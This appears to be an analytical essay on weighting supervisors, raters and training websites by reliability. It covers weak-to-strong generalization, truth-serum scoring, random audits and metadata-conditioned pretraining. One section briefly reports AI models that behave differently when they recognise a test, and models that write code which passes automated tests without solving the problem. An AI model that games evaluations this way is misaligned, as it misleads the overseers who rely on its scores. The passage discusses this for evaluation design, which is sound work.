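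The weak supervisors in that study had learned their tasks from correct labels, whereas the firm's coders haven't studied medicine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested supervisors on unfamiliar material. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs. For each of 19 kinds of distortion, they had it label distorted photographs and trained a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model did worse than its supervisor in 11 of the 19 cases.

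Jeon and colleagues also trained sets of 20 weak models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. This weakens the case for carrying a track record across domains, because sources that look about equally good in the old domain may differ a lot in the new one.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy is to let the strong model set the weights. It first learns from examples on which all the weak models agree, then adjusts each weak model's weight as training continues. It usually gave the most weight to the best weak model, although it was not given the correct labels. They report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best alternatives, depending on the task type. One test moved from an Indian medical exam to an American one. But if all the weak models share a mistake, the strong model will start by learning it, much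 as the Dawid–Skene method does when most raters share an error.

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy might not give the right weights for training. Suppose rater A gets 20% of labels wrong at random, while rater B gets only 10% wrong, but all of B's mistakes come from one false belief about warfarin. With enough labels, a model can average out A's mistakes, but it will learn B's false belief, so A's labels are better for training even though they are less accurate.

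Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for linear models. How well the student performs depends on how much of a supervisor's error it absorbs. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is the same in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

More unlabelled data wouldn't solve the problem. Li and Cai describe two situations in which a pair of supervisors produce the same labels, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Finding the right weights takes some correct labels, and the number required depends on the number of supervisors, not on how complex the student is. The firm may therefore need only a small set of physician-checked answers to choose among a few sources, if the result for linear models roughly holds for larger ones.

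### Scoring people without knowing the answers

If the firm has no correct labels, it can compare sources with one another. The simplest method penalizes each rater for distance from the crowd. If the crowd puts the chance that a drug is safe at 70% and a rater says 60%, the penalty is the squared gap, 0.01.

In forecasting, closeness to the crowd predicts accuracy surprisingly well. Atanasov and Himmelstein found that among the Good Judgment forecasters who worked alone, closeness to the crowd on half of the questions correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other half. Using accuracy instead of closeness raised the correlation to 0.74. With only each person's first forecast on a question, closeness correlated at 0.52. In a smaller study of 175 forecasters, the correlation was about 0.44, and closeness was slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than excellent ones. That makes sense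 because someone who knows more than the crowd loses points for disagreeing with it.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* calls for tournaments that keep scoring short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance debates about the long term. One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which can score a forecast for 2100 today because it rewards people for predicting what a group of accurate forecasters will say. But superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded people for predicting those underestimates.

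The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for their estimate of how others will answer. This gives an informed minority a better chance of having its answer accepted, for example when most of 100 raters wrongly judge that two drugs are safe together.

| Raters | Their answer | Share they expect to answer "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | Safe | 80% |
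| 35 | Unsafe | 70% |

On average, the raters expect 76.5% to answer "safe" and 23.5% to answer "unsafe". The real figures are 65% and 35%, so "unsafe" is more popular than they expected. A related rule that picks the "surprisingly popular" answer would choose "unsafe", even though most raters answered "safe". The reasoning is that people who know about a rare interaction usually know that most others haven't heard of it.

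The truth serum turns this into a score for each person. The main part is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, about 0.23 for "unsafe" and 0.76 for "safe". Everyone who answered "unsafe" gets ln(0.35 / 0.23) ≈ 0.42, and everyone who answered "safe" gets ln(0.65 / 0.76) ≈ −0.16. A second part rewards good predictions of the split. It costs the 35 about 0.01 each and the 65 about 0.06.

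Now suppose the drugs are safe, and the 35 raters have all read the same mistaken article. They know that most people haven't read it, so they give the same answers and predictions as before. Every score stays the same, but now the method rewards the raters who are wrong and picks the wrong answer, because it can't distinguish a minority that shares knowledge from one that shares a mistake.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses a similar idea to set weights. Each person's weight is proportional to the gap between their own probability and the average probability they expect others to give. Suppose three raters give 90%, 40% and 50%, and expect averages of 60%, 50% and 50%. The gaps are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so the weighted average is (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.4 = 77.5%, while the simple average is 60%. The third rater gets no weight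 because they think they know nothing that others don't.

A test of the method used 459 people and 500 true-or-false statements from school science. After an adjustment that pushed the combined probabilities toward 0 or 1, the method beat a simple average by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale based on the Brier score. Making the same adjustment to the simple average left a gap of 6.2 points, so most of the improvement came from the weights. The method didn't do best on the easiest statements, where most people already knew the answer. It also assumes that people's private information is independent given the true answer, which fails if they have all read the same article.

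*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which surveyed experts about computers that might have experiences of their own, cautions that skill at predicting peers' answers may not be good evidence that a person's own views are correct. The survey compared this skill with about 50 of the participants' other responses. Only four of the correlations were significant, when two or three would be expected by chance. Participants who predicted their peers well did tend to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds.

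Peer prediction is a family of methods that reward an answer for helping to predict what another source will say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to score three Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The only judge was Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Across 85 domains, larger models received higher average scores, and scores tended to be higher in domains where accuracy was higher.

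Peer scores that track accuracy would be very useful to a firm whose judges are weaker than its chatbot. But researchers can only show that the scores track accuracy by using questions with known answers. If the firm relies on them for disputed medical questions, it is assuming that they track accuracy there too. Coherence weighting has the same limitation.

### When a source knows that someone is scoring it

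A rater who recognizes a gold question may look up the answer, then rush through the rest of the batch. This would violate the firm's assumption so far that a source works the same way on gold questions as on everything else. If the rater is right 95% of the time on recognized gold questions and 70% of the time otherwise, adding more of the same gold questions will make the firm more confident in the 95% figure, which is too high for the rest of the rater's work.

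An AI model's record on checkable tasks can also be misleading. Developers and outside evaluators have reported that some models mention in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test, and that some behave differently on tasks they identify as tests. Models rewarded for passing automatic tests have also sometimes written code that passes without solving the problem. These reports mostly concern agents and safety tests, so they don't show how often an AI judge grades more carefully when it recognizes a gold question (one with a known answer).

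A model can also learn to satisfy its graders without recognizing that it is being tested. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have learned a great deal about human behavior, which could make it easy for them to learn to imitate a human supervisor, including the supervisor's mistakes. A judge that reports what is true and a judge that reports what physicians will accept would get the same score on every question that physicians answer correctly. Their scores would differ only on questions that physicians get wrong, and gold questions are chosen to avoid those.

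### Hidden questions and random checks

The firm can hide gold questions among ordinary ones. If a source recognizes a share g of them, its measured accuracy will be

0.95 × g + 0.70 × (1 − g),

using the same figures as before. When it recognizes 40%, it scores 80%, which is closer to its real accuracy of 70% but still too high. Hiding them well is difficult, because gold questions need clear answers and many real medical questions don't have them. The firm would do better to take gold questions from real users' conversations than to write neat ones for the purpose.

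The firm can avoid the problem by choosing which answers to check after the work is done. It collects 10,000 answers, picks 100 at random, and pays physicians to examine them thoroughly. Since nobody knew in advance which answers would be checked, a source couldn't have taken special care over them. If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 100 answers is typically within about five percentage points of it.

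Random checks also give raters a reason to be careful. Suppose careful work costs a rater $1 of extra time per answer and reduces the chance of a mistake from 30% to 10%. If the firm checks 5% of answers, care lowers the chance of a detected mistake by 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percentage point, so the rater gains from being careful only if a detected mistake costs them more than $100. If the firm checks 20% of answers, that threshold falls to $25.

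Small samples often miss rare failures. If a judge makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 checked answers.

Physicians may also be unable to settle some of the sampled answers. If they settle 80 of the 100 and find the judge right on 64, its accuracy on the settled answers is 80%. Its accuracy on the whole sample could be anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on how many of the other 20 it got right. The firm should report that range, because leaving out the unsettled answers would mean assuming that the judge is just as accurate on the hardest questions.

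Some of those answers will become known later, as new trials finish or patients return to their doctors. The Forecasting Research Institute expects its next group of tournament questions to resolve in 2030, which will let it compare people's accuracy over the first few years with their accuracy over five to eight. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Waiting is less practical for AI judges, because by 2030 the firm will almost certainly have replaced the ones it uses today.

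In the meantime, the firm could sort its checked questions by how long physicians took to settle them, such as a minute, an hour or a week, and compare the judges at each level. If the same judges come out ahead at every level, the firm has some reason to favour them on questions that physicians can't settle at all. If the ranking changes between the one-minute and one-hour questions, the firm should give the judges nearly equal weights on anything harder.

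## Should training text be weighted by how reliable its source has been?

The firm's chatbot learns most of what it knows about drugs from websites, before anyone rates its answers. Some of these sites are far more accurate than others, so the firm might want to give the better ones more weight in training. But the firm has the same problem here as with its raters, because it may have checked a site's programming advice without knowing how accurate its health pages are.

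### Four ways to make a source count for more

Training adjusts a language model so that it gives a higher probability to the documents in its training data. If each document i has a weight wᵢ, training minimizes

loss = −Σ wᵢ × ln P(documentᵢ),

where P(documentᵢ) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1.

Filtering sets the weight of some documents to zero. This saves computing, but the model learns nothing from the discarded documents. Repeating a document three times has roughly the effect of a weight of 3 and takes three times as much computing. Scaling the loss allows any weight, such as 0.4, but a document that hardly counts takes as much computing as one that counts fully.

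*ANML* (2026) offers both filtering and a version of repetition that selects documents with probability proportional to their weight. The weight is a product of several scores, including one for verification and one for the contributor's track record. Scores of 0.1 and 0.15 on these two multiply to 0.015, while two scores of 0.8 give 0.64, about 43 times as much. The experiments used filtering and kept the top 70% of the data. The track record is one number per contributor, so someone with a good record on code would get the same credit for text about medicine.

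Labelling leaves every weight at 1 and puts the source's name in front of the document. The model then learns P(document | source). *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains what this changes by imagining training data that come only from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to guess the source from the text so far:

P(next word) = P(next word | Wikipedia) × P(Wikipedia | text so far) + P(next word | Reddit) × P(Reddit | text so far).

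Suppose the text so far is about taking two drugs together, and the next word is "safe" 10% of the time on Wikipedia and 50% of the time on Reddit. If the text is equally likely to have come from either site, the model gives "safe" a probability of 30%. If the text is labeled as coming from Wikipedia, the model gives 10%. The label lets the model separate the two sites' claims, but it doesn't show which site is right, so the model has to learn that from the rest of the data, if it learns that at all.

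### Can a model learn which source to rely on?

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this with invented sources. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. Some documents defined an alias, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for its source.

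In the first stage, the training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers. For example, if a definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the other tag never matched, so a definition might link "abc" to Socrates while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. The definitions and answers were in separate documents, and the model had to connect them.

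The second stage trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. All were correct, and no questions or answers showed which tag was reliable. When the researchers then asked about the new people, the model answered more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source in the second.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groups of people, so the spelling of a tag can't explain the result. They also tested the model on people it had never seen defined, because it could guess the answers to some questions, such as those about gender, fairly well. They call the effect "small but significant" and show its size only in graphs.

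Another control complicates the result. Some second-stage definitions carried a third tag that the model had never seen. Asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better when the definition carried the new tag than when it carried the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, but perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

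The effect grew with the tag's record. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on true ones with the bad tag. A model could therefore readily learn the few mistakes on a site that is nearly always right.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as a kind of inference, in which the model uses facts from earlier training to explain what it sees later. It also cites a similar finding by Berglund and colleagues from 2023. In both cases, "reliable" means consistent with the rest of the training data, not necessarily true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could make the sites that repeat it look reliable.

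Their experiment also used the same six kinds of question about famous people in both stages, so it can't show whether a tag that was reliable on biography would affect what a model learns about chemistry. Questions on another subject would be easy to add to the second stage.

### Site names in ordinary training

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied labels as a remedy for low-quality text by training models on invented biographies and measuring how many facts they stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text described a group of people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The junk reduced the models' capacity for the useful facts by up to a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of two. When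 the useful facts appeared 300 times, the junk reduced capacity by a factor of three, and adding the token eliminated that loss.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can find the valuable sites by themselves. But the junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, only rarer. When the junk came from just 1,000 people, and so was very repetitive, it did no harm. So the token marked facts that were worth memorizing because they would come up again, and a site that repeated the same falsehoods would presumably benefit just as much.

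In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the real web address of each document's site in front of the text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without one. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests. A standard model scored 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

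Two variations make it less clear that the model had learned which sites are reliable. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the meaning of the name didn't help, although a model could still learn a site's record under a random name. Replacing the address with a short description of the document's topic gave 56.6%, even though a topic has no track record. Gao and colleagues think that labels help mainly by grouping similar documents. They suggest that the model may learn to favour useful groups, or may just organize what it learns better, without learning which groups are good.

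The labels also affect answers after training. On a test of common sense, a model trained with web addresses scored 60.9% when the question followed a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. But invented addresses such as "factquizmaster.com" helped too. An invented site has no track record, so the model must have been responding to the kind of site the name suggested.

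Later studies have found that the benefit depends on the details.

- Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' method. Mixing labelled and unlabelled text throughout training did work with full web addresses, and their model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The gain appeared only when the test prompt included worked examples.
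- *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found a possible reason. Models trained with labels were worse at working out the hidden context from a short prompt, presumably because the label had usually supplied it.
- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers labelled its training text with type, language, domain and source. The technique has therefore moved beyond small experiments.

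Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) came closest to labelling text with a reliability score in *Beyond URLs*, where they put a quality score in front of each page. A score rounded to one of three levels didn't help, but a score about ten times finer saved as much training text as web addresses did. Using both the score and the address gave no lasting advantage over ordinary training, which is odd if they supply different information about quality. The score was another AI model's rating of how educational a page was, so a clear, well-organized page that gave the wrong dose of a drug could score very well.

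### How finished models use a source's name

A model that had learned from its training data which sites are accurate should change its answers more when a more reliable site disagrees with it. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues tested this on 13 models in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The models changed their answers by almost the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. A site's popularity made about twice as much difference as its reliability, but both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at accepting true claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones.

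These results depend on a single reliability score for each site, which combines several organizations' ratings. Many of the questions were about facts such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. A site's general rating might be a poor guide to its accuracy on such questions. If so, a model would be right to give the rating little weight, though the models' preference for popular sites is harder to justify.

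Some models rank types of source sensibly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim was enough to reverse the preference. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared the credibility that image-reading models assign to eight news outlets with the outlets' ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It treats those ratings as one contested professional standard, so a match wouldn't prove that a model had learned which outlets are accurate.

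One study, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), directly tested whether models carry a source's track record from one subject to another, although it put the record in the prompt rather than the training data. It described a village where two people forecast the level of the river. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Each then explained other local events. They might attribute a summer fever, for example, to goat pens on the east bank or to the spirits of a burial ground.

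Five of the six models gave more credence to natural explanations from the better forecaster, but hardly any more to spiritual ones. In four of the five, the difference remained when the prompt said that people in this world took spirits to exist. So the models did limit how far they carried a track record, but they still applied a record of predicting river levels to the very different task of explaining a fever, without any evidence that the two skills are related. Guan never reveals the true causes, so the study can't show whether this was a mistake.

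### Estimating a site's accuracy from its facts

To weight sites by accuracy, the firm first has to measure their accuracy. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) developed a way to do this at Google, described in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 16 programs to extract simple claims, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), from more than two billion webpages. The method jointly estimates which claims are true and which sites are accurate, much as the Dawid–Skene method does for raters.

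The extraction programs make far more mistakes than the sites. A program that looks for "A, the president of B" may record B as A's country when B is a company. If the firm blamed the sites for such mistakes, it would distrust many good sites.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five programs. Counting every combination of page and program, there are 12 reports that Obama is American and 12 that he is Kenyan. Three of the programs mostly agree with each other, and the other two make many mistakes. After allowing for this, the method concludes that four pages say he is American, two say he is Kenyan, and two don't say. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, a page's vote has a weight of

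ln(10 × 0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 2.7.

"American" gets 10.8 and "Kenyan" gets 5.4, which makes "American" 99.5% likely. The weight is higher than the 0.41 that 60% accuracy gives on a yes-or-no question, because two pages are unlikely to choose the same wrong answer by chance.

A site's score is then

Σ P(site states the fact) × P(fact is true) / Σ P(site states the fact).

Suppose the programs extract three facts from a site. The first two are probably true (0.99 and 0.95), and the probabilities that the site states them are 1.0 and 0.9. The third is almost certainly false (0.01), but there is only a 10% chance that the site states it. Weighting each fact by the chance that the site states it gives the site a score of 92%. An unweighted average would give 65%.

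The method scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. Dong and colleagues checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 to be trustworthy. The other 15 failed because of trivial facts, facts unrelated to the site's main topic, or extraction errors. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of the number and importance of links to a page. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all were in the bottom half for accuracy. A firm that judged accuracy by popularity would misjudge many sites.

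Recent scores are often cruder. *DataRecycle* (2026) cites this work as the motivation for one part of its trust score, but that part counts a page's references without checking its facts. The score also rises with names, numbers and a neutral tone, and the paper says it isn't a calibrated probability that a claim is correct. *CRED-1* (2026) gives each site one score, based mostly on whether it belongs to a category such as "reliable", "mixed" or "conspiracy". A smaller part of the score depends on fact-checks and falls to about zero at 50 claims, however much the site publishes. A huge site with 50 bad articles would therefore score as low on this part as a small site that publishes little else.

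### One score for a site, or one for each topic?

Dong and colleagues' method can score a site separately for each kind of fact, such as dates of birth or nationalities, and even for each kind of fact on each page. But 74% of pages had fewer than five extracted facts. When there are fewer than five, the method pools them with others from the same site, first across pages and then, only if there are still too few, across kinds of fact.

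The table gives some idea of when this helps by showing the average squared error in the method's estimates of whether facts were true.

| Starting point | Error without pooling | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Assume every site is 80% accurate | 0.105 | 0.090 |
| Use known facts from a database | 0.054 | 0.059 |

Pooling helped when the method had no known answers and hurt slightly when it had some. Much of the pooling was across pages rather than subjects, so this is only indirect evidence about transfer. Pooling also let the method estimate 96% of the facts instead of 86% when it started from the database.

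Five facts is a very short test, so shrinkage would be better than a fixed cutoff. With shrinkage, the site's record on other topics would gradually lose influence as the firm checked more of its medical facts.

The initial influence of that record should depend on how strongly sites' accuracy on one topic correlates with their accuracy on another. Dong and colleagues don't report this correlation, but researchers with similar data could calculate it in the same way as for raters. It is probably higher for an encyclopedia, where the same editorial rules apply to every article, than for a forum, where different people answer different questions. The firm might therefore give a programming forum's health section almost no credit for the programming answers.

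The method can score only simple facts, and it infers whether they are true from which sites state them and how accurate those sites seem to be. A site that copies birth dates correctly may still give poor advice about chest pain. Using this score to weight everything on a site therefore assumes that a site with accurate simple facts also has accurate explanations and advice. Using the other available scores requires a similar assumption, since a rating of a site's news coverage was not meant to measure its medical accuracy.

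No training study seems to have tested weights based on a site's accuracy by topic. The experiments with web addresses left the model to learn how to use the label, and those with quality scores measured something other than accuracy. *MAPLE* (2026) offers a good design to copy. It trained models on news articles with and without labels for web address, country and continent, keeping the amount of data and the type of model the same. Researchers could use this design to compare equal weights, one weight per site, and one weight per site and topic, testing the models on facts that reliable and unreliable sites disagree about. If the models trained with one weight per site did worse on medicine than those trained with equal weights, then applying a site's record on other topics to medicine would be harmful.

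### The cost of relying on a few sources

If the firm weights a few sites heavily, its model may lose facts that appear only elsewhere. In Gao and colleagues' data, the most common 2% of addresses made up 65% of the text, so a firm that kept only those would discard about a third of it. The discarded text would include many small sites on unusual subjects, and most of the trustworthy sites that Dong and colleagues checked by hand had few important links.

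Removing some of a fact's appearances matters even if others remain. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. A rare drug interaction that appears on one official site and 50 patient forums might become much harder to learn if the firm removed the forums. But if the firm keeps the forums, their junk can crowd out useful facts. Labels are attractive here because they recovered much of the capacity lost to junk in that experiment without removing any text.

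Giving a few sites heavy weights also makes a model more dependent on their mistakes. Suppose nine sites are each right 80% of the time and a tenth is right 95% of the time. If the nine err independently and the model learns the answer most of them give, it will be right 98% of the time, compared with 95% if it learned only from the tenth. But if the nine copied from one another, the model would be right only 80% of the time, and the firm should prefer the tenth.

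Copying affects the reliability scores as well as the training, because sites that copy one false claim seem to confirm it, like raters who share an error. Dong and colleagues knew about this problem, but methods for detecting copying couldn't yet handle billions of pages. Removing near-duplicate pages helps only when the wording is similar. If four health sites take their doses from the same reference book and describe them in their own words, the firm will see four accurate sources that agree. Independent sites rarely get the same dose wrong in the same way, so the firm could look for shared mistakes and count the sites that share them as one source.
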